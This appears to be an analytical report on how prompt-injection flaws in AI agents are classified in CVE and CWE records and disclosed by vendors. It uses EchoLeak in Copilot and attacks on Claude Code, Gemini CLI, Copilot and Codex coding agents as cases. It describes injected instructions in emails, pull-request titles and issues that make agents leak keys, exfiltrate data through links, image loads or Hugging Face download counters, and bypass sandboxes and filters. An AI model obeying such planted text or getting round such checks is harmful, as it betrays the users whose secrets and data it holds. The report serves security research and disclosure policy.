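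These gaps cause problems for databases that reuse the record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) states that there is currently no vendor fix or workaround, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the record came out. GCVE shows that on 16 November 2026 EPSS estimated about a 7% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. In July 2025 the estimate was about 0.1%. Attackers may still be sending emails of this kind, but the November estimate is of little use to Copilot customers because Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier.

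Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 and the NVD at 7.5. Both considered the attack easy to carry out remotely and the possible loss of confidentiality high. The scores differ because Microsoft, unlike the NVD, added a small loss of integrity and set the "scope" component to "changed", which in CVSS means that the damage reaches beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw. The disagreement over scope is partly about the boundary that Ravia describes. The damage spread beyond Copilot only if the documents it can search count as a separate system.

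Microsoft also changed the record's label for the cause. On 20 February 2026 it replaced the original label, CWE-77, for command injection, with CWE-74, a broader label for injection of any kind. Microsoft has never used CWE-1427, the catalogue's entry for injection into a model's prompt, although the GitLab record described earlier was given that label in February 2025, four months before Microsoft published EchoLeak.

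With so little detail, a reader cannot easily distinguish EchoLeak from other flaws in the same product. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduces a Copilot record from October 2025 that has the same title and 9.3 score as EchoLeak's record, and almost the same description. The CVE rules recommend including enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones. A reader cannot tell from these two records whether the October flaw was a new attack route or a gap left by the EchoLeak fix.

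Researchers who classify records have the same difficulty. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. It identified roughly 2,000 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those involved conventional flaws. The true share could be lower. The October record lists the cause of the Copilot flaw as "command injection", a familiar programming error, so a classifier that relied on the description could easily have filed an attack on the model as an ordinary bug.

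### Four views of prompt injection

The security researcher Joseph Thacker earns money from bug bounties, the payments that companies offer for reports of flaws. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that prompt injection is usually a delivery mechanism, and that the real flaw is whatever the product lets the model do next. He gives the example of an application that answers questions about a user's email. An attacker who sends the user hidden instructions might steal a summary of the inbox in three ways:

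| How the data gets out | Thacker's remedy |
|---|---|
| The application loads an image from an address containing the data | Ask the user before loading outside content, or load images only from trusted sites |
| The agent emails the data to the attacker | Ask the user to approve each outgoing message |
| The agent opens a web page whose address contains the data | Block web requests, ask for approval, or allow only addresses the user has supplied |

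In each case the developer can stop the theft without making the model immune to injection. Thacker thinks this is true about 95% of the time, though that is a rough estimate rather than a count. He also recommends instructing the model to ignore commands in emails, but warns that attackers can usually get around this.

Thacker has a financial reason to care about the distinction. He complains that companies treat separate reports as duplicates, and don't pay for them, because each mentions prompt injection. His point still holds for a public database. If the database had one entry for "prompt injection" in this application, a developer who fixed the image problem might close the entry without fixing the other two ways out.

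Thacker makes an exception for agents whose judgement is itself the product, and accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in those cases. Suppose a company uses an agent to read security logs and raise alerts, and an intruder writes text into the logs telling the agent to ignore the intrusion. Restricting the agent's tools would not help, because the harm comes from the missing alert. A person could review every log entry, but then the company would not need the agent.

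His friend Daniel Miessler, another security specialist, thinks prompt injection is always a vulnerability. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) counts as a vulnerability anything that attackers can target and that adds to a system's total risk. He compares an application that uses a language model to the Pope, who has to walk through crowds. Being close to thousands of people makes the Pope vulnerable whatever weapon an attacker chooses, even though his job requires it. Miessler worries that if people treat such a risk as just part of the job, they will stop looking for ways to avoid it, which might include a body double for the Pope, or a new design for language models that separates instructions from data.

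Miessler also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website reaches a database and runs there as a command. Security specialists call SQL injection a vulnerability, and he argues that to be consistent they should call prompt injection one too, because both attacks work by confusing instructions with data.

This comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from his. The entry he cites for SQL injection, CWE-89, belongs to a catalogue of weaknesses, not of vulnerabilities in particular products. By the same reasoning, prompt injection is a weakness, and EchoLeak is a vulnerability that resulted from it.

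The third view is that prompt injection is a weakness, not a vulnerability. This fits the vocabulary of both catalogues and is close to the definition in Willison's *Prompt injection*, which describes a class of vulnerabilities in software built on language models. But almost any product that lets a model read outside text has this weakness to some degree, and nobody proposes giving every such product a CVE number at release. Something else must also be wrong with the product, and classifying prompt injection as a weakness does not help a CNA decide what that is.

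The fourth view comes from David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark parts of a request as data so that the database never runs them as commands. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

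David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model and should instead limit the damage the model can do. One rule he recommends is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Copilot could not have searched internal documents while reading an outsider's email, but it would also have been less useful to an employee who wanted to compare a supplier's email with the company's files.

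These views conflict less than their titles imply. David C himself calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, and Miessler agrees that it is harder to fix than SQL injection. Miessler also accepts that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its effect. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of calling something a vulnerability. Miessler wants companies to keep the underlying problem on their list of risks, even if they can't fix it yet. Thacker wants developers to know which part of their product to change. Thacker's approach suits CVE records better, because a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product and is supposed to help people fix or avoid it. Miessler's approach is better for a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer records.

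### The CVE rules applied to three cases

The current CVE rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and are not retroactive, so they cannot change EchoLeak's status. They are still a good test of these arguments because CNAs must now use them for new cases. The rules have no separate criteria for prompt injection. A CNA may not reject a report merely because the product uses AI, and should lean towards assigning a number when it cannot reach a clear decision. However, conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's examples of security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or another violation of security policy.

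If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to insult him, the shop may be embarrassed, but the customer has not gained access to anything or affected anyone else's use of the chatbot. He has broken the shop's rules about language, which are not a security policy, so this is not a vulnerability.

A small change to the example can change whether it counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767, which describes how users of OpsTree REMS could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck rated the severity as medium because the instructions were confidential and could help someone plan further attacks. A harder case would be a stranger who posts a product review containing hidden text that makes the shop's chatbot insult every other customer. The stranger would control what other people see, which is arguably a loss of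 integrity. A CNA that cannot decide whether such a case is a vulnerability should assign it a CVE number.

Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a malicious email until it gets past a product's injection filter, but does not show that the email can do any harm. Under the CVE Program's rules, the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. The program reworded this rule in August 2026 to make it clearer.

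The classifier in EchoLeak is an example of such a technique. Ravia notes that malicious instructions can be written in any language or tone and on any topic, and that developers lack good examples for training a classifier to detect them. David C warns that attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. If each successful rewording got its own CVE number, the list would fill with entries that all had the same remedy.

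The rule has two exceptions. The first covers techniques that are fundamentally ineffective. This exception is awkward to apply because a very poor filter, such as one that only blocks a short list of phrases, would qualify for a CVE number more easily than a fairly good one. The second covers a specific flaw in how the vendor built the filter. For example, a filter that accidentally skipped everything after the first thousand words of an email would have an ordinary bug that the vendor could fix.

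EchoLeak clearly passes the test for security impact, because the attacker gained access to private data. Microsoft also decided that its own product had a vulnerability, and the rules recommend that other CNAs agree when a vendor decides this.

The discoverers' two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. On its page, Aim Labs blames Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations could stop Copilot from reading external emails. EchoLeak qualifies as a vulnerability on either account, because the rules recommend counting default settings that allow direct exploitation.

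### How many numbers

It is harder to decide how many vulnerabilities EchoLeak involved. Microsoft assigned one CVE number, but Ravia describes the main attack as a chain of three vulnerabilities: the prompt injection, the gap in the link filter and the bypass of the image restriction.

The rules recommend separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix independently. The flaw in the link filter probably qualifies. Microsoft could have updated the filter to recognise the missing form of link without changing anything else, and that would have blocked this version of the attack. The gap was also dangerous by itself, because an employee who clicked on such a link would have sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft could have closed the route through Teams separately too.

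Other rules favour a single number. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should count as one vulnerability, and the route through Teams was harmless unless something could first put an image containing private data into Copilot's answer. A CNA that is unsure whether two flaws are independently fixable should also assign one number. Microsoft has not explained in detail what it changed, so outsiders cannot determine how many numbers the rules require. One number is defensible, but developers would have learned more about what went wrong from two or three.

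Better records could make the choice less important. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should capture how vulnerabilities combine into an attack. A record for EchoLeak could then list each failed defence, whether or not it had its own CVE number.

A related problem is how to assign numbers when many products use the same language model. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4, and other products built on that model could have been open to similar attacks. The rules require one shared number if the underlying product can't be used securely, and separate numbers if it can.

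David C's view is more sensibly read as supporting separate CVE numbers. He thinks developers cannot make the model itself secure, but he also describes ways to limit what a confused model can do, and Thacker gives specific fixes. If a product built with those limits counts as secure, each product that lacks them gets its own number. Taken literally, his view of the model would favour a shared number, which could put a large part of the AI industry under one CVE record, with thousands of affected products and no remedy. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers anyway.

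Thacker's log-reading agent remains a problem because he believes that no change to the application can protect it. If he is right, the rules would require one number to cover all such agents. That record would mainly be a warning against using language models to read logs, which is closer to the purpose of a weakness catalogue.

An incomplete fix makes counting even harder, because the rules let a CNA either reuse the original CVE number or assign a new one. Suppose a vendor responds to an attack by improving its filter, and researchers get past the filter four more times over the next year. A CNA could record five vulnerabilities, or only one, perhaps because it considers the later bypasses ordinary failures of an imperfect filter. Two vendors with identical products and problems could therefore have very different totals.

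CNAs also disagree about whether a flaw exists. Undated minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the program's rules, describe a case in which one CNA did not at first consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but another did and published a record. Some participants said these decisions can be ambiguous, especially when the guidance does not clearly cover the situation. With agents, the vendor usually gets the first chance to decide whether an issue is a vulnerability.

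### Why indirect injection may need another label

CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", looks like the obvious label for prompt injection. It is a subtype of CWE-77, the label Microsoft first gave EchoLeak.

"Neutralization" means processing input so that the receiving program cannot treat it as a command. CWE-1427 therefore describes a product that was right to accept the text but handled it badly when building the prompt. That description fits a chatbot that combines a customer's question with the developer's instructions in a way that lets the question override them.

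In an indirect injection, the mistake may come earlier. A developer could argue that Copilot should never have given the model an outsider's email and confidential documents at the same time, however carefully it distinguished them. The root cause would then be misplaced trust in the email, so indirect injection might need a different label. The mapping notes in CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* also warn that a different label might be needed for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and for prompts into which a developer has accidentally put sensitive information.

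The entry is somewhat inconsistent on this point. Its main description also covers systems that retrieve material from outside sources, such as Wikipedia, and advises developers to treat that material as potentially malicious. An analyst relying on the description would probably choose CWE-1427 for EchoLeak, but one relying on the mapping notes might not.

One record from November 2026, CVE-2026-123653, uses both explanations. The flaw affects a function in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source coding agent, that finds documents for the agent to read. The CNA, VulDB, labelled it both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, the latter for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. The record lists the last affected version, the repaired version and the exact change to the code. A record of a prompt injection flaw can therefore be as complete as the one for curl when the vendor publishes its code and its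 fix.

EchoLeak could reasonably have had any of several labels:

| Label | Type of flaw | Why it might fit EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77 | Command injection | The model treated text in an email as a command |
| CWE-74 | Injection of any kind | The same reason, in broader terms |
| CWE-1427 | Poor handling of input to a model's prompt | Copilot did not keep the email separate from genuine instructions |
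| CWE-349 | Accepting untrusted data along with trusted data | Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal documents |
| CWE-1426 | Poor checking of a model's output | The link filter missed a dangerous address in the answer |
| CWE-441 | Confused deputy | Copilot used the employee's access on the attacker's behalf |

Cisco says the catalogue added CWE-1426 specifically for AI-generated output. The same update added an example to CWE-77 of someone manipulating a model's output to inject commands, so Microsoft's original choice also had some support.

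Each label points developers to a different repair. The CVE rules allow a record to list several causes, and EchoLeak's record would be more useful if it listed more than one. It lists only CWE-74, so a search for prompt injection flaws by CWE-1427 will miss the best-known example.

Other classification systems have the same problem. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten major risks for applications that use language models. Ravia places EchoLeak in three of the ten categories and considers prompt injection the best fit. Reddy and Gujral assign a category to each step of the attack and use at least five. Both approaches are reasonable, but they would give different totals for incidents in each category.

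### The AI Working Group's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance since at least 2024. In December 2024, one CVE Board member was concerned that outside organisations might shape the program's approach to AI if it did not set its own limits soon (CVE Board, 2024). By 8 January 2025, the program's AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers (CVE Board, 2025). Later that month, the Board heard that the group was also working on a survey, a series of blog posts and clearer terminology (CVE Board, 2025).

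The working group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) on 1 October. It was meant for organisations that release products with AI features and covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. The chip company Nvidia takes a similar position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on the difference between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They also supported a proposal to publish case studies, but did not decide whether the playbook should be a white paper or a blog post.

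The program does not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026. The best available account of the group's thinking is second-hand, from Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran. Keller reports that, under the group's early conclusions, prompt injections that amount to getting past a detector would generally not receive CVE numbers, but those that produce a recognised security problem, such as exposing personal data, could.

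On this account, EchoLeak would qualify and the researcher's reworded email would not. The August 2026 rules give the same result. They do not specify how to count the flaws in a chain of failed defences or which label to give an indirect injection, and Keller reports no conclusions on either point.

Keller also claims that prompt injection cases typically do not receive CVE numbers, because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a defect that can be patched. His example is seven issues in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data. But many cases do receive numbers, including EchoLeak and those recorded under CWE-1427, and in some of them the vendor made an identifiable repair. If Keller is right about the ChatGPT issues, whether similar leaks receive numbers has depended on the vendor. The number of CVE records for a company's agents would then partly measure how willing that company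 is to publish them.

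## Three hijacked coding agents: why vendors fix flaws without publishing them

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. All three companies had confirmed his findings and paid him for them, but none had issued an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Flaws like these have no record, so better labels and faster enrichment don't help.

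### How a comment could take over an agent

Developers use GitHub to store code and discuss changes to it. They propose changes in pull requests and report problems as issues. A service called GitHub Actions can start a program whenever someone submits either one. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws, Google's Gemini CLI Action does routine coding tasks, and GitHub's Copilot Agent works on issues that a developer assigns to it.

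These agents have access to secrets, such as the key that lets them use a language model and the tokens that open the code repository. They also read text written by strangers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used indirect prompt injection against all three:

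| Agent | Where the instructions were | What happened | Payment | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The agent ran commands and reported credentials as a security finding | $100 | Blocked one command and edited the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | The agent published its own key in a comment | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
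| Copilot Agent | An issue, in text hidden from human readers | The agent searched for secrets and got past a network firewall | $500 | No specific change reported |

The whole attack ran within GitHub, according to Cyber Security News' *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, so the attacker needed no other website or server. Claude Code and Gemini CLI started work automatically, while Copilot started only after a developer assigned it the issue.

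Anthropic received its report in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The company asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a $100 bounty in November. GitHub first called the report it received a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid a bounty in March 2026. It classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

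Guan doubts that the fixes solved much. Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked a single command, `ps`, which lists running programs, instead of limiting the agent to the tools that a security review needs. Guan thinks the attack would still work on Anthropic's agent with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published another way for text in GitHub issues to expose secrets, through a related product, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action.

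The attacks on Guan's three agents have been demonstrated but have no known victims. The Next Web says such vulnerabilities are already "being exploited in the wild", but it gives no example of a real theft through any of the three agents.

### Who pays for publicity

Publishing an advisory immediately creates problems for the vendor, because journalists may write about it, customers will ask questions, and attackers learn where to look. Most of the benefit goes to customers, who can update the product, replace their keys and check whether anyone has misused them. If the vendor stays silent and an attacker later steals a customer's key, the customer bears the loss and may never connect it to the flaw.

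A vendor can reason this way without meaning any harm, especially if it believes its fix has already protected everyone. This may be nearly true for a hosted service, as in the EchoLeak case, but customers would still want to know the exposure dates so they could search old logs for signs of theft.

The belief is wrong when customers run the software in their own workflows. Many teams "pin" a tool to one exact version so that nobody can slip malicious code into their systems through an update. A pinned copy keeps its flaws until someone changes the version number, and the owner has no reason to do that without a warning. Customers who take this precaution are therefore the most likely to miss an unannounced fix. Their scanners will not flag a flaw that has no CVE number, and their security teams cannot track a fix they have not been told about.

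Prompt injection gives vendors another reason to hesitate to publish. An advisory usually names a safe version, but a vendor that has only added warnings to a model's instructions cannot truthfully say that one exists. The Next Web also argues that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. Customers could still act on a notice that offered no complete fix, by keeping valuable secrets away from any agent that reads public comments or by stopping it from running automatically.

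Vendors also have more reports to sort than they used to. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that, within one week in August 2026, Microsoft paid a record $20 million in bounties, Apple capped the number of bugs a researcher can file, and Google repriced its rewards. All three were responding to the number of bugs people now find with AI. Staff struggling to answer reports have less time to write advisories, particularly optional ones.

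### A fix in a library that few users knew

Guan had a second dispute with Anthropic, over the sandbox that limits which websites Claude Code can contact. A user might allow only addresses ending in `.google.com`. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains how an attacker could get around this with an address made up of the attacker's own site, an invisible null character, and then `.google.com`. The sandbox approved the address because of its ending, but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to the attacker's site.

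Guan reported the flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. He objected that the company had fixed the flaw without a CVE number or a mention in its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw earlier, added the fix to the public code of the sandbox-runtime library on 27 March, and included it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March.

Given those dates, Anthropic was right to call the report a duplicate. But a public change to a library is a poor way to notify Claude Code users who have never heard of the library. Guan made the same complaint about an earlier sandbox flaw, in which a setting meant to block all outside connections allowed them all. That flaw did get a number, CVE-2025-66479, but Anthropic assigned it to the library and did not warn Claude Code users.

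The null-character flaw still reached a public collection, the OECD's incident monitor. According to the machine-written summary in its entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), Anthropic patched the flaws without disclosing them or issuing advisories. The summary leaves out Anthropic's side. The monitor files the entry among incidents and hazards, even though nobody is known to have lost data. When a vendor publishes nothing, the surviving record may be a summary of press coverage like this one.

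### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how AI companies handle reports of flaws. They took 264 vendors from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, published for nine AI categories. They searched each vendor's website, bug bounty platforms and search engines for disclosure policies, and found 168 policy documents. They then classified every passage about AI and used archived copies to trace how the policies changed up to August 2025.

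They found no way to report a flaw to 96 (36%) of the vendors. About 40% ran a bug bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI issues.

The policies that did mention AI varied widely in what they accepted:

| Type of report | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
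| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages come from small numbers. Only 14 of the 264 vendors' policies took a position on prompt injection, so the 71% represents ten vendors. Vendors were most willing to accept reports of familiar kinds of damage, such as access to someone else's data. They usually refused on the grounds that the behaviour was expected or that the researcher had shown no real impact. A researcher may therefore have more success describing Guan's attack as "stolen repository tokens" than as "prompt injection".

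Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain which AI reports they want or at least where to send them. The 115 "silent" vendors take security reports, but their own policies do not mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors either have no reporting channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Anthropic, Google and GitHub are all in the proactive group. Anthropic and Google are among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues call "active supporters" because they encourage AI reports and give researchers detailed guidance. GitHub is one of eight that send AI issues to a separate channel without a reward. But all three kept quiet about Guan's findings, while Cursor, a coding-tool company whose policy did not mention AI, patched a prompt injection flaw and published an advisory about it. Vendors decide separately whether to accept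 a report and whether to tell customers about it, and the study measured only the first decision.

### Bounty terms and safe harbour

Researchers who use a bounty programme must accept its terms. In the policy it posted on 7 May 2026, Anthropic supports their right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has confirmed it in writing. The policy itself sets no deadline for this confirmation, although it refers researchers to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs those reports to the bounty programme. Researchers may still tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' products.

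The May policy might also explain why a flaw rated 9.4 earned $100. Under it, Anthropic pays that amount for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation, and normally treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as outside its core products. Guan was paid six months before this version, so different terms may have applied, but the amount and the outcome match. Under terms like these, the reward depends partly on how the vendor responds to a flaw as well as how serious it is.

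Researchers who break the terms risk losing legal protection as well as their payment. Testing another company's system can violate computer crime laws, so some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. Anthropic's promise covers people who, in its sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Publishing without the written confirmation could put that protection in doubt.

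A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. Guan's attack on Anthropic's agent ran on GitHub's service, so anyone repeating it would want a safe harbour from each company.

### First refusal and the duty to publish

The CVE Program's rules give researchers some ways around a reluctant vendor. Rule 4.2.1 calls a CNA's first chance to assign a number the right of first refusal. Once a flaw is public, the CNA has 72 hours to use it. For a flaw that is still private, the rules require a timely response but set no fixed deadline. What the researcher can do next depends on the answer:

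- If the CNA decides that there is no vulnerability, the researcher must use the program's dispute process.
- If it accepts that there is one but chooses not to assign a number, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, to assign one and publish the record. A researcher whose own organisation is a CNA with the right scope can do this directly.

GitHub's answer to Guan, "known architectural limitation," could mean that GitHub saw no vulnerability or that it saw one it did not plan to fix. The second reading would not excuse GitHub from assigning a number, because the rules recommend one whether or not a fix exists.

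The rules also require a CNA to offer a way to request numbers without conditions that prevent their assignment or the publication of records. If it doesn't, it loses its right of first refusal, and the researcher can go to another CNA. This would arguably apply to a vendor that was a CNA and took requests only through a bounty programme with an open-ended ban on publication. But the rule doesn't release the researcher from the bounty terms, so going to another CNA could still put the payment and the safe harbour at risk.

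Rule 4.2.2.2 comes closest to a duty to publish. It recommends that a CNA disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". Guan's findings appear to meet both conditions, since Anthropic rated its flaw critical and customers with pinned versions had to act themselves. Editing the documentation was not enough, because someone who installed the agent months ago has no reason to read its setup instructions again.

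Without rule 4.2.2.2, a vendor could avoid the other CVE rules by staying quiet, because those rules recommend a number for a flaw that is public or soon will be, and generally forbid a CNA from assigning one to a flaw it does not intend to disclose. But rule 4.2.2.2 uses the word "should", which in these rules means recommended rather than mandatory. A Root must review serious or repeated failures to follow the rules, and the CVE Board can revoke a CNA's status, but one quiet fix seems unlikely to lead to that. The current version of the rules also took effect after Guan published, and legal duties to report are a separate matter.

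### Whether to report every successful injection

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a blog post from April 2025, argues that the usual disclosure process is a bad fit for prompt injection. A researcher privately reports a prompt that works, and the vendor blocks it and calls the problem fixed. Another prompt then works, often the same day. Customers believe they are safe, but the underlying risk has not changed.

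The post recommends treating injections like malware instead. When security specialists discover a new malicious program, they publicly share a digital fingerprint of it as soon as they can, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Formal disclosure should be for mistakes in an agent's architecture, such as giving it a tool it should never have had.

This is a good argument against issuing a CVE record for every successful prompt, and it is consistent with the rule against counting every bypass of an imperfect filter as a vulnerability. But it doesn't justify silence, and the post calls for more public discussion of injections because customers cannot choose sensibly between agents if vendors hide the risks. On this view, a vendor that calls a flaw an architectural limitation has a reason to publish it.

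Guan's reports mostly meet the post's standard. He too says that prompt injection "is not a bug", and he blames the decision to put powerful tools and secrets in the same place as text from strangers. Customers can act on this fact about architecture. The Next Web adds that a thief can do the same damage with a stolen token however he got it.

The comparison with malware is weaker on the question of when to publish. A malware fingerprint helps security software recognise one exact file and is of little use to an attacker. A working prompt can help attackers immediately, and blocking its exact words barely helps defenders. Giving the vendor some private notice before publication is therefore reasonable when it can remove a tool or close a route by which data escapes.

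Reporting a flaw privately can also fail completely. Khan's *Clinejection* describes an agent that sorted issues for Cline, itself a coding agent. An attacker could have used the agent to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's official releases, and then sent malware to Cline's users. Khan tried several times to contact the Cline team, which dealt with the problem only after he made it public.

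### The flaws that did get numbers

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on three coding agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own code repository with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame the flaws on careless customers.

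Meged found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, then two more, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. In the first, the agent's safety checks treated a command option as harmless text when it named a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run such commands, he stole secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval.

The third flaw involved Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and publicly counts how often people download each one. Claude Code could fetch anything from the site without asking its user. An attacker could post many files there, then use a prompt injection to make the agent download the ones that spelled out a secret. In a simple version, the attacker would post one file for each possible character in each position of a password, then read the password from the counters that had gone up.

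The official record, CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), covers only this third flaw, as CVE-2026-54316. GitHub, as the CNA, published it on 23 June and listed the affected versions, from 0.2.54 to the last one before the fix in 2.1.163. GitLab's notice of the flaw, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), is dated 17 June. In an advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, Anthropic told users that automatic updates had already delivered the fix and that anyone updating by hand should install the latest version. The official record rates the flaw's severity at 6.0, while the NVD entry reproduced by Intruder rates it at 9.1, partly because the NVD also counted a serious loss of integrity.

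Google published its advisory earlier, on 24 April. *Gemini CLI* (2026), OSV's copy of the advisory, describes two problems and gives them a combined severity rating of 10.0. When running unattended, Gemini CLI trusted settings files in whatever folder it was working on, including folders from strangers. In one mode it also ignored its owner's detailed list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could run commands that weren't on the list. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, but not Guan, whose attack had worked on the same GitHub Action.

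Google Cloud published CVE-2026-12537 two months later, on 24 June, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The CVE's description covers only the malicious settings file, not the ignored command list, so a search of CVE descriptions for prompt injection would miss it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists severities of 10.0 and 7.8 under two versions of CVSS.

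Meged's third target was OpenAI's Codex. In its first stage, the agent could write instructions into a file that a later, more privileged stage would trust. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted, but that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable. Neither Underhill nor Witts mentions a CVE number for this flaw.

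The two numbered flaws were easier to publish than a general warning about prompt injection. Each came from an identifiable mistake in the software, such as approving a whole website when only parts of it were safe, and in each case the vendor could recommend a repaired version. Google also had a practical reason to publish, because its fix changed how Gemini CLI behaved and some customers' workflows would not have worked properly until they changed their settings.

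These differences do not fully explain why Guan's findings got no CVE numbers. Anthropic's fix for his attack was also a specific change, to a tool that customers ran in their own workflows. Another flaw in GitHub Copilot did get a number. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists CVE-2025-53773, an August 2025 flaw in which a prompt injection made Copilot edit a settings file and approve its own commands. The vendors' judgement therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the technology. That judgement may be changing at Anthropic, which has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to a staff notice in SecurityWeek.

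Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows how a CVE number helps customers. Red Hat's OpenShift Dev Spaces includes Claude Code 2.1.138, which is older than the repaired version. Red Hat lists the product's status as "Fix deferred" and offers no suitable workaround. Its customers never installed Claude Code themselves, but they can at least see that they have a vulnerable copy and decide whether to keep using it.

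### One form for many recipients

A flaw like Guan's concerns several companies at once, and each has its own reporting system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 such systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

1. Researchers often do not know that a reporting channel exists or what will happen to their report.
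2. Systems differ in which flaws they accept and how they classify them.
3. Some forms ask for too little and others for too much, with totals ranging from 7 fields to 53.
4. Recipients seldom pass reports on to others who need them.
5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

The proposal, also called FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that accepts any kind of flaw or incident. The answers to its first questions classify the problem and determine which other questions appear. Only six of its 17 to 30 fields are compulsory. The form produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

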